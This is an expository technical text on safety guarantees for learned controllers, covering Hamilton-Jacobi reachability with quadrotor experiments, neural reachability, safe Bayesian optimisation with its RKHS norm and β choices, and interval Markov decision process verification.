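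Most systems have no such simple formula for V, so a computer works backwards from the end of the flight. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the calculation for discrete time steps:

V(x, k) = min { l(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d), k+1) }

Here f gives the next state, and V equals l at the last step. The formula sets V to the smaller of the present distance from failure and the best value the controller can guarantee from the next state. The opponent picks d after seeing u. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that real wind does not respond to the controller this way. The opponent gets this advantage because, whatever action the controller chooses, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for that action.

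Fisac and colleagues solved the continuous-time version, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, on a grid of heights and velocities. In this version, the max-min term becomes the Hamiltonian, the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V against the worst disturbance.

While V is positive, the filter leaves the learned controller's commands unchanged. When V reaches zero, the filter replaces the command with the action that raises V fastest, which for a falling quadrotor is full thrust. Control engineers call this a least-restrictive override. A gentler correction would be enough if the disturbance bound were right, but Fisac and colleagues preferred the strongest one because the bound might be wrong.

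### Learning to fly from free fall

The first flight, on a Pelican quadrotor, tested the override alone, with a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² at every state. A motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's state, and a separate on-board controller stabilised its sideways motion. The learned controller used policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which adjusts feedback gains by trial and error. The quadrotor's target height alternated between 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres.

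The team initially set all the gains to zero, so the first command was zero thrust and the quadrotor fell. When it reached the boundary of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the vehicle came to a hover slightly above the floor. For a while, control switched rapidly between the filter and the learner. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb towards its target. The vehicle never crashed, and after 60 seconds it was roughly following the target, with the filter intervening only in the steep descents.

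The interventions slowed the learning because the algorithm learns from the consequences of its own commands, and it gained little information while the filter was overriding them. The success also depended on the ±1.5 m/s² bound, which the engineers had chosen conservatively and which was not revised using data from this flight while it was under way.

### A bound based on ten seconds of data

In the second flight, the Pelican began with the same bound and hand-tuned gains but re-estimated the disturbance as it flew. After 10 seconds, the program fitted a Gaussian process to the data and computed a new safe set, which took about two seconds. The new set was too large because 10 seconds of flight had provided too few data points to estimate the disturbance bound accurately.

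The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the predicted interval. The online test overrode the learned controller several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a third safe set, larger than the first but smaller than the second. After that, the test did not override the controller again. Later in the flight, the quadrotor entered states that the original bound would have ruled out. It stayed within the last computed safe set for the whole flight, including the time before the program computed that set.

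This flight shows why fitting a model to more data doesn't make a safety filter steadily more reliable. The conservative first bound was safer than the data-based bound that replaced it, and the vehicle depended on the online test until more data arrived.

### Testing the bound in flight

The safety theorem only requires the disturbance bound to be correct along one curve of constant V, for any value between zero and the present V. Suppose V is now 0.43 metres. The states where V is exactly 0.2 metres form a curve in the plane of heights and velocities, and the vehicle cannot reach the floor without crossing it. If the true disturbance lies within its interval everywhere on this curve, the safe action can always stop V from falling below 0.2 metres, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere.

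The global test would compute the probability, given all measurements so far, that at least one such curve exists, and switch to the safe action when this probability falls below a threshold. This is hard to compute because a curve contains infinitely many states and the errors at neighbouring states are correlated. The program has to sample points and calculate the probability that all their intervals hold at once. According to Fisac and colleagues, numerical methods could do this efficiently for only about 25 points in total across all the curves. Testing each curve separately and taking the best result gives a lower bound on the probability and allows 25 points per curve, but this was still too slow for some robots' on-board computers. The intervals would probably also need to be wider, as they do for coverage along a whole run.

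The quadrotor therefore used a local test, which considers only the present state. Suppose the program computed the safe set when the Gaussian process predicted a disturbance of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so the 95% interval runs from −0.98 to 0.98. New measurements then shift the prediction to −0.8. If the standard deviation stays the same, the probability that d lies in the original interval drops from 95% to 64%. With a threshold of 80%, the filter would take over and return control once the confidence recovers.

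This test is fast, but it guarantees only that the safe action will keep V from falling at this moment, with a probability at least equal to the current confidence. The bound stays valid longer when the disturbance and the interval change more slowly from state to state. If d is inside the interval and 0.5 m/s² from its nearest edge, the Lipschitz constants of d and of the interval add up to 1, and the state changes at a rate of at most 10, then the paper's formula guarantees that the bound holds for 0.05 seconds. The vehicle could still enter a region where the bound is wrong at every state and the safe action cannot prevent a crash.

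### The fan

The third flight tested a disturbance that the designers' bound did not cover. A lighter quadrotor, the Hummingbird, followed a slowly rising and falling height target, with the disturbance bound fixed at ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the ground that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the floor. The on-board controller had to work harder to keep the vehicle steady, which disturbed the vertical motion.

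Without the online test, the quadrotor repeatedly struck the ground. With the test, it detected the mismatch near the floor, climbed away and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight. When the target height returned to that region, the filter again kept the quadrotor from following it.

Fisac and colleagues call this strong evidence that the local test is an effective best-effort method. The comparison shows that the test prevented these particular crashes, but they reported only one trajectory with it and one without, which is too few to estimate how often it would fail. The fan was also a favourable case because the airflow grew stronger as the quadrotor descended, which let it measure the disturbance while it still had room to climb. A sudden gust a few centimetres above the floor might leave no time to react.

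The fan also violated the assumption that d depends only on the state, since switching it on changed the force at a given height. Older measurements then pull the estimate towards a disturbance that no longer exists. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that recent data count for more.

### Errors that depend on the action

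The model assumes that the disturbance does not depend on the thrust command, but some common errors do. Suppose full thrust provides 14.8 m/s² of upward acceleration, which leaves the net 5 m/s² used above, and a weak battery then reduces the thrust by 10 per cent at every setting. The model overestimates the thrust by 1.1 m/s² in a steady hover. The error is largest at full thrust, which the filter uses in an emergency, where it reaches 1.5 m/s². A safe set based on hover data would allow 0.51 metres for stopping from 2 m/s, but the vehicle would need 0.57 metres.

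Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, include such errors in the game. They train five neural networks, each predicting one part of the motion that is independent of the action and another that is proportional to it. For each part, they set a separate error bound at three standard deviations of the networks' predictions. In a simulated pendulum test with 300 training samples, the resulting safe set lay entirely within the true one, while a set computed from the networks' average prediction alone included unsafe states.

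They also tested the method on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, which carried a payload and had to stay within a rectangle. The robot left the rectangle when it started from either of two states that the average model classified as safe, but stayed inside when it started from either of two nearby states in the robust safe set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error bounds are heuristic.

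*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also allows errors that depend on the action, and its method needs no physical model. The method relies on the dynamics entering the Hamilton-Jacobi equation only through the Hamiltonian. Replacing the Hamiltonian with something that is never larger gives a value function that is never larger either, so the computed safe set lies inside the true one.

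The earlier *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) obtains such a lower bound from recorded velocities and a Lipschitz constant. Its method assumes that the velocity at another point could differ from a recorded one by up to the constant times the distance between the two points. In one of Oh and colleagues' test systems, the constant was 2.42 and the typical speed was about 0.2. At a distance of 0.2 from the nearest recording, the method must allow for an error of 0.48, more than twice the typical speed, even where the dynamics hardly change.

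Oh and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian process to the velocities as a function of state and action, and use

Ĥ(x, p) = max over u of { p·μ(x, u) − β √(pᵀΣ(x, u)p) }

where p is the gradient of V, μ is the predicted velocity and Σ is its covariance. The first term is the predicted rate at which an action raises V, and the second subtracts β standard deviations of that rate. If the predicted rate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then β = 4.73 leaves only 0.03.

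They choose β so that the intervals cover all states and actions at once with a stated probability, whereas Fisac and colleagues used pointwise intervals. In the first test, which had two state variables, β = 2.15 would give 90% coverage at a single state and action. Covering all 15,129 state-action combinations on the grid at once with the same probability required β = 4.73. A second way of choosing β also covers the points between grid points, but gives smaller safe sets.

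| Test system | Observations | Share of true safe set found with a Lipschitz constant | Share found with a Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the assumed Gaussian process | 100 | 51% | 68–79%, depending on the required probability |
| Random polynomial | 50 | 11% | 92% with the best kernel, 57% with the worst |

The comparison gave the older method an advantage, because Oh and colleagues calculated its Lipschitz constant from the true dynamics, which an engineer would not know. None of the computed sets contained an unsafe state. But both tests were simulations with two state variables and noise-free data. The stated probability also depends on the assumption that the dynamics come from the chosen Gaussian process, and the second test shows how much the result can vary with the kernel.

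### The cost of a grid

All of these examples have few state variables because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, Fisac and colleagues' two-variable model needs 10,000 grid points, and a six-variable model needs a trillion. A full quadrotor model, which also includes horizontal position, tilt and rotation, has twelve variables and needs 10²⁴. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of grid methods at six variables. Some systems can be split into smaller parts and solved separately, and Bansal and colleagues describe quadrotor models with six and ten variables for which this works.

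For other systems, researchers replace the grid with a neural network. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network that outputs V for a given state and time. Correct values to train on are hard to generate, so the training uses the Hamilton-Jacobi equation itself. At randomly sampled states, it penalises the residual, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. It also requires V to equal l at the final time. Training starts at the final time and gradually extends to earlier times. Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated the method on a collision problem with nine state variables and a narrow-passage problem with ten.

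A network can handle more variables, but its errors are no longer guaranteed to be small or on the safe side. For the quadrotor falling at 2 m/s from half a metre, the true V is −0.07 metres. If the network overestimates V by 0.1 metres, it outputs 0.03, and the filter lets the fall continue. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that, under technical assumptions, the network's error vanishes everywhere as the training loss approaches zero. Actual training stops before the loss reaches zero, and *ConDR* (2026) points out that a positive residual pushes the learned value above the true one. Jang and Xiao (2026) warn in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that a network covering many obstacle layouts can wrongly classify states as safe in rare layouts, with no sign of the error.

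Some recent methods try to keep the remaining errors from making unsafe states look safe. *ConDR* trains the network towards a subsolution, a function that stays below the true V, and Jang and Xiao build a bound on V into the structure of the network's output. Feng and colleagues give extra weight during training to states that the network classifies as safe but that lead to failure in simulation. They tested their method on problems with up to 80 state variables and on a small physical racing car that used more than 16,000 sensor inputs.

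Other researchers check the network after training. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for states that the network misclassifies and use them to retrain it. They report no safety violations in real racing experiments. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) use statistical tests to find the largest part of a learned set that meets a required safety level, and they demonstrate the method on a simulated robot. Their guarantee is probabilistic, whereas the original game covered every disturbance in the allowed set.

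When a system has unknown dynamics and many state variables, the model and the value function are both approximate, so both contain error. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) estimates a Hamiltonian from data and solves for V with a neural network, on a simulated lunar lander with six state variables. The uncertainty term in its Hamiltonian covers the error in the estimated dynamics but not the network's error in approximating V. The evidence that the safe set is conservative therefore comes from simulated trials rather than a proof.

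## The constant that Gaussian process guarantees depend on

Oh and colleagues could calculate β because they assumed the true dynamics were a random draw from their chosen Gaussian process. Many other guarantees treat the true function as fixed and assume a limit on how strongly it varies. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when engineers get this limit wrong or ignore it. They tested SafeOpt, which tunes a controller by trial and error on the real machine while trying to avoid unsafe settings. SafeOpt models the controller's performance rather than the system's next state, but it uses the same kind of error bound as many learned dynamics models, including those in the verification framework described in the next section.

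### Tuning without an unsafe trial

Let x be a controller setting, such as a feedback gain, and let f(x) be its performance. SafeOpt searches for the setting with the highest performance, but it may try only settings where f(x) is at least h, the safety limit. It starts from one or more settings that the engineer knows to be safe. Each trial runs the machine and gives a noisy measurement of f(x). A violation could wreck a robot, or harm a patient when the algorithm adjusts a brain stimulator, so the limit applies from the first trial and the engineer cannot use a few failures to adjust the algorithm.

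SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the trials so far, with controller settings as inputs and measured performance as outputs. The earlier formulas for the mean and variance then give a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every setting x. K is still the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of data points. The noise variance that the user enters has its own symbol, λ, because it may differ from the true noise variance.

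The algorithm then takes μ(x) − βσ(x) as a lower bound on performance and keeps the highest lower bound found for each setting. It extends the safe set with a Lipschitz constant L, the most that performance can change per unit of distance between settings. If the lower bound at a safe setting is 0.6 above the limit and L is 2, every setting within a distance of 0.3 is also safe. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might help enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt tries the one with the widest interval. The procedure is safe if the lower bounds are correct at all settings and after every trial, so its safety depends on β.

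### An interval for one function

The 95% intervals that Fisac and colleagues used in flight are Bayesian. If we drew many functions from the Gaussian process and simulated noisy measurements of each, the interval at a given input would contain the true value in 95% of cases, averaged over all the functions. A real machine has only one true function. If its value at an untested setting far from all the data is 2.5, and the Gaussian process predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 misses it. Repeating the measurements will not help, because noise did not cause the error. The Bayesian statement is still correct, since such functions are rare among the random draws.

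A frequentist guarantee treats the function f as fixed and only the measurements as random. For SafeOpt, it requires that the bounds hold at all settings and after every trial in, for example, at least 95% of repetitions. No method can achieve this for every possible function, because f could take any value between the tested settings. The guarantee must therefore restrict f in advance, usually by assuming that a certain norm of f is at most B.

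The kernel determines the norm. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains weighted sums of kernel functions centred at different points, a₁k(x,x₁) + a₂k(x,x₂) + …, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is the total of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ,xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. If k(x,x) is 1 for every x, a single kernel function multiplied by 3 has norm 3, and a function with norm B never exceeds B in magnitude.

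The norm is large when a function changes quickly compared with the kernel. If the kernel value between two settings is 0.9, a function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.03, while a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.5. With a longer length scale that raises the kernel value to 0.99, the second function's minimum norm rises to 14. The right value of B therefore depends on both the kernel and the machine.

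### The standard bound and its conditions

The most common bound in analyses of SafeOpt comes from a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan. As Fiedler and colleagues restate it, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error |f(x) − μ(x)| is at most βσ(x) for every x and after every trial, where

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B is an upper bound on the norm of f. R describes the size of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. γ is the maximum information gain, the most that any choice of trials could have revealed about f, and it grows with the number of trials. δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

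For R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.53, so β is about 2.5 if B is 2 and about 10.5 if B is 10. Suppose a setting's predicted performance is 0.5 above the safety limit and σ(x) = 0.1. With B = 2, its lower bound is 0.25 above the limit, so SafeOpt may try it. With B = 10, the lower bound is 0.55 below the limit, so SafeOpt may not try it. The data are the same in both cases, so whether SafeOpt may try the setting depends on the engineer's guess of B.

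The theorem allows each trial to depend on the results of earlier ones, as SafeOpt requires, but its other conditions are more restrictive. The noise must average zero whatever happened before, so a sensor with a constant offset violates this condition. The kernel must stay fixed, although users often refit its length scale as data arrive. Finally, f must belong to the kernel's function space, which for the popular squared-exponential kernel contains only infinitely smooth functions. If the performance curve has a kink, for example where a motor reaches its torque limit, no finite B is correct.

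The theorem's requirement that λ be at least 1 is easy to overlook. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of only 0.01, far below that minimum. Setting λ = 1 allows the formula to be used, but a single trial then reduces the standard deviation at the tested setting from 1 to only 0.71, compared with 0.10 when λ = 0.01.

### A bound that a computer can evaluate

The quantity γ is also hard to compute. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a quantity calculated from the actual data. For λ below 1, the version in the 2024 paper is

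β = B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

With a log determinant of 20, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, β is 7.1 when B = 2 and 15.1 when B = 10. The 2021 theorem lacks the division by √λ. This matters when λ is small because, at a setting tested once, the noise shifts the prediction by almost the full size of the noise, while σ(x) is only about √λ.

The engineer can compute this bound only after collecting the data, so she can't use it to predict how much the uncertainty will shrink. SafeOpt doesn't require that prediction, because it recalculates its bounds after each trial. The 2021 paper also gives a simpler bound without the determinant, but it requires independent noise and trials chosen in advance, whereas SafeOpt chooses each trial from earlier results. Both of the 2021 bounds contain B. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives another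 error bound, for Gaussian measurement noise.

### What happens with β = 2

According to Fiedler and colleagues, all implementations of SafeOpt that they knew of had replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. This voids the guarantee, but the heuristic might still work in practice. To test this, they generated 100 random functions with norm 10 on the interval from 0 to 1. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process to each data set with the correct kernel and noise level. They checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere.

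On average, it left this band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation of that count was 3,882, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and rarely for many others. The preprint by Fiedler and colleagues gives the same counts but describes the check as running from −2 to 2. Most of that range contains no data, so failures would be less surprising.

A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial, because SafeOpt might never go near the place where the bound fails. The team therefore ran SafeOpt itself. On one function, which they selected because it showed many violations, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included at least one unsafe trial. The average over all 100 functions was 3.95% of runs. They defend selecting that one function by arguing that a safety guarantee has to hold for every function it covers, which is correct for a frequentist guarantee.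 The average is more informative for an engineer who wants to know how often β = 2 fails on typical problems, although it also depends on how the team generated the functions.

### What happens with a wrong B

The team also ran SafeOpt with a computable β, δ = 1% and different values of B. The true norm was always 10.

| Choice of β | Runs that did not get started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
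|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Calculated with B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Calculated with B = 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Calculated with B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

Final performance measures what fraction of the gap between the safety limit and the best possible performance the algorithm closed. With the correct B, there were no unsafe trials. With B at a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was still below the guaranteed 1%, but the guarantee applies to each function separately, and on the worst function the rate was more than 13 times as high. With B at twice the true norm, two thirds of the runs did not get started because the bounds were too wide for SafeOpt to certify new settings. An engineer who doesn't know the true norm and so chooses a very large B may therefore end up with an algorithm that never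 tries a new setting.

Even with a correct B, the guarantee can fail if the kernel is wrong. In another test, the team calculated β with the true norm but gave the Gaussian process a length scale four times too long. As in the example with two settings, the longer length scale makes the required norm larger, so the old value of B no longer applies. The paper reports unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above 1%. Using a kernel from a different family with the right length scale barely changed performance.

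### Why engineers cannot supply B

In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues suggested that engineers might derive B from domain knowledge, and left the method to future work. By 2024, Fiedler and colleagues knew of no way to do this in any non-trivial case. Mathematicians have several exact descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. But an engineer who knows the mass of a robot and the strength of its motors has no procedure for calculating B from these facts. She also can't easily tell whether a guess of 50 is high enough to be safe.

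A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret because it limits slope. An engineer may be able to say that changing a gain by 0.1 will not change the tracking error by more than two centimetres. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulation as sources for such a limit. Estimating it from trials on the machine would be circular, because the limit is needed to keep those trials safe.

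Even so, some performance measures have no finite Lipschitz constant. One is the long-run cost of a linear-quadratic controller, which the same paper mentions as a quantity to optimise. For the earlier scalar system with a = 1.2 and b = 0.6, the long-run variance of the state is 1.6 times the noise variance at a gain of 1, 13 times at 0.4 and 50 times at 0.35. It grows without limit as the gain approaches one third, where the system becomes unstable. No finite L or B covers that range, so the engineer would have to use a different measure, such as the cost of a short trial.

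### Safety from slope alone

SafeOpt applies a Lipschitz constant L to the lower bounds from the Gaussian process. Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), that applies it directly to the measurements. If a trial gives the measurement y and the noise never exceeds E, the true performance at that setting is at least y − E. At any setting a distance d away, the performance is at least y − E − Ld, so LoSBO adds every setting where this value is at least the safety threshold h to the safe set.

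With h = 0, y = 1, E = 0.1 and L = 3, settings within a distance of 0.3 are certain to be safe if E and L are correct. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad kernel or a small β can no longer cause an unsafe trial, so the engineer can adjust both freely during the search.

In the same comparison, LoSBO with β = 2 had no unsafe trials, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, which was better than SafeOpt with the correct B. Oh and colleagues, by contrast, found that a Gaussian process did better than a Lipschitz constant, but they assumed that the dynamics came from the Gaussian process and so did not need B.

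The comparison favored LoSBO because the team calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which no engineer could do. They did not report a test with an L that was too small. In the example above, if the true slope were 6 instead of 3, the performance at a distance of 0.3 could be as low as −0.9, well below the limit. An L that is far too large would shrink the safe region and stall the search, just as a large B does. LoSBO also requires noise with a known maximum, which excludes Gaussian noise, and there is no proof that it will eventually find the best safe setting. The argument for LoSBO is that engineers can judge a slope better than a norm, but the simulations did not test this.

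### What samples reveal about B

Another group of methods finds error bounds by optimisation. They search for the highest and lowest values that any function with norm at most B could take at x while still fitting the data. When the data have no noise, the answer is a formula. Let s be the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the data. Then

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)√(B² − ‖s‖²)

where ‖s‖ is the norm of s and P(x) is the standard deviation that a Gaussian process would give for noise-free data. In the earlier example with values of 1 and −1, ‖s‖ is 4.5. The factor multiplying P(x) is then 2.2 for B = 5 and 8.9 for B = 10. For B = 4 no function fits, so the data prove that B is too small. For noisy data, Fiedler and colleagues point to a 2020 method by Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones, which requires the noise to have a known limit.

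Data can show in this way that a value of B is too low, but not that it is high enough, because f might vary more between the samples. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) try to estimate how much of the norm the samples miss. They compute s for denser and denser sets of samples and record how its norm increases. They prove that if f is somewhat smoother than the kernel's space requires, the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as a power of the spacing between samples. They then fit a curve to the computed norms to estimate the final value. Suppose halving the spacing twice raises the squared norm from 80 to 95 and then to 98.75. Each increase is a quarter of the one before. If this pattern continues, the squared norm will approach 100, so the estimate of the norm is 10. A second algorithm uses a similar calculation to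 estimate an upper bound on the norm.

The method needs noise-free samples that are safe to collect. An engineer who wants to replace a slow predictive controller with a fast approximation can get such samples, because she can calculate the slow controller's output for any state without moving the robot. The method does not suit SafeOpt, whose measurements are noisy and limited to settings already known to be safe. The theory also does not cover the squared-exponential kernel used in most of the SafeOpt experiments above. Finally, the estimate is extrapolated from a finite number of samples, so a narrow peak between them would not affect the fitted curve, and B would be too small.

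## Model checking an unknown system through interval Markov decision processes

An error bound on a Gaussian process covers a single step, but an engineer usually wants to know about a whole run, such as whether a robot will reach its charging station without first driving into a stairwell. In *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) answer such questions by turning the learned dynamics into a finite model and passing it to a model checker, a program that exhaustively calculates whether the model satisfies a logical formula.

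The finite model is an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The interval version gives only a lower and an upper bound for each probability. It therefore represents every ordinary model whose probabilities lie within the bounds, and these models form the uncertainty set.

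### From recorded data to transition intervals

Jackson and colleagues assume that the next state is f(x, a), where x is the current state, a is one of finitely many actions and f is unknown. The sensors are noisy, but the motion is not random. The method fits one Gaussian process for each combination of action and state variable, so a system with two variables and two actions needs four. The Chowdhury-Gopalan theorem then bounds the error of each prediction.

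Next, the program cuts the region of interest into cells, and each cell becomes one state of the finite model. The cell edges follow the edges of goals and obstacles, so no cell lies partly inside one. One more state represents everything outside the region. Once the model enters that state, it stays there, so leaving the region counts as a permanent failure.

To find the transition intervals, the program encloses all the next states the learned model predicts from one cell. Suppose they fit in a box that lies inside a target cell with 0.05 to spare on every side. If the regression error stays below 0.05 throughout the starting cell, the system must land in the target cell. If the theorem guarantees that bound with probability 0.98 for each of two state variables, the transition has a probability of at least 0.98², or 0.96, and its interval is [0.96, 1]. For a cell that lies 0.05 away from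 the box, the same reasoning gives [0, 0.04]. If the box straddles the edge between two cells, each cell's interval is [0, 1].

The program sets the error margin for each pair of cells to the distance between the box and the edge of the target cell. An earlier version of the method, in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020), used one margin for all pairs. With cells 0.25 wide, the team set it to 0.12, since taking more than 0.125 off each side of the target cell would leave nothing. When they made the margin much smaller, the theorem could no longer guarantee that the error stayed within it, and the lower bound on safety fell to zero almost everywhere.

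Because the motion is not random, the same action from the same state always has the same result. The 0.96 therefore expresses confidence that the regression is accurate enough, not a frequency an engineer could observe by repeating the run. In Parker's example, the chance of success and the confidence in the model were separate numbers, but here a single probability covers both.

The theorem also needs the norm bound B. Jackson and colleagues give a formula that divides the largest value of |f| by the square root of the smallest kernel value between any two states in the region. This formula is incorrect. For the smoothest function that falls from 1 to −1 between two inputs with a kernel value of 0.9, with the interval between them as the region, the formula gives a bound of 1.05, but the true norm is about 4.5. They check an inequality for each pair of inputs separately, but the proof needs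 a property of all the inputs together. Any guarantee that takes B from this formula is therefore unproven. The rest of the method is unaffected because it works with any valid error bound.

### A formula and its three possible answers

Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens in what order. In the paper's first test, the formula is

P≥0.95 [ ¬O U D ]

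where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". In words, the probability that the system reaches region D without entering region O beforehand must be at least 95%. Other operators describe the next step, a deadline, or staying in a region forever. Formulas can also contain other formulas. One example in the paper requires a 95% chance of reaching a target while passing only through regions that are either safe or carry less than a 1% risk of entering an unsafe region in the next step.

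Suppose a single action from one state leads to the goal with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, to failure with probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and back to the same state with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The model checker computes the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actual probabilities within these intervals to make the system fail. The three minimums add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the adversary to distribute. The adversary adds 0.10 to failure, bringing it to its maximum, and the other 0.15 to staying. The resulting probabilities are 0.60 for the goal, 0.15 for failure and 0.25 for staying.

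Robust value iteration calculates the effect of such choices over many steps. It starts by giving the goal a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0. In each round, it replaces the value of every undecided state with the lowest average of next-state values that the intervals permit. To find that average, it sorts the next states by value and gives the spare probability to the worst ones first, as the adversary did above. The example state has a value of 0.60 after one round, 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75 after two and 0.79 after three, and its value approaches 0.80 with further rounds. The values after one, two and three rounds are also the guaranteed probabilities of reaching the goal within that many steps.

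The most favorable probabilities are 0.80 for the goal, 0.05 for failure and 0.15 for staying, which give 0.80/0.85, or 0.94. The true probability of success therefore lies between 0.80 and 0.94. The state belongs in the "yes" set if the formula requires 0.75 and in the "no" set if it requires 0.95. If the formula requires 0.90, the state is undecided, and only more data or smaller cells can resolve it. An ordinary Markov decision process with the midpoints 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 would give 0.875, so the state would pass a requirement of 0.85 even though the intervals cannot prove that the requirement is met.

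When several actions are available, Jackson and colleagues use the worst action for the lower bound and the best one for the upper bound. "Yes" then means the system satisfies the formula under every controller, and "no" means no controller can make it do so. To design a controller, an engineer would instead pick the action with the highest worst-case value. Jackson and colleagues do not do this, because their controller receives noisy measurements and cannot determine with certainty which cell the system is in.

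### Why the adversary may choose afresh at every state

Robust value iteration computes the worst-case probabilities separately for each state and action. This is correct only if the uncertainty set allows every combination of these local choices, a property called rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an uncertainty set as rectangular if it can be split into independent sets, one for each state-action pair. An interval model always has this property, because each interval limits one transition and nothing links the intervals at different states.

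In a real system, the unknowns at different states often have a common cause. Suppose a drone has to pass through two gaps in a steady wind of unknown direction. In a west wind, it gets through the first gap with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7. In an east wind, the two probabilities are swapped. In either wind, the drone gets through both gaps with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. An interval model stores only [0.7, 0.9] for each gap, so the adversary can choose an east wind at the first gap and a west wind at the second, which lowers the guaranteed probability to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

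The guarantee still holds, but it is lower than necessary. The same happens with a learned model, since f is one fixed function. If the regression underestimates the speed in one cell, it probably does so in the next cell too. But the adversary may choose errors in opposite directions for the two cells, or change the error when the system returns to a cell. Dean and colleagues' robust controller had a similar weakness, because it guarded against systems that change from step to step.

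Researchers accept this conservatism because it makes calculation fast. According to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an algorithm can find the best robust policy in polynomial time if the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that restricting the adversary's choices gives less conservative results but makes the problems harder to solve.

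### Tests with two state variables

Jackson and colleagues tested the 2022 method on simulated systems with two state variables, each between −2 and 2. The first system was linear, and they checked it against the formula about reaching D before O. With 100 data points, the program could already place some cells in the "yes" and "no" sets. With 500 and then 2,000 points, the undecided area shrank towards the result for known dynamics, but more slowly as the data set grew. Some cells remained undecided even with known dynamics, because they contained both starting points that satisfy the formula and points that violate it. The paper maps the undecided cells but does not give their share of the total.

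For a second linear system, with 200 data points, the average gap between the upper and lower probabilities narrowed as the team raised the number of states in the finite model from 37 to 1,601, with diminishing returns. The calculation took 16 seconds with 65 states and a little over 8 minutes with 1,601. Value iteration took only 0.2 seconds of the longer run, and the program spent nearly all the rest enclosing the predictions and bounding the errors for each cell.

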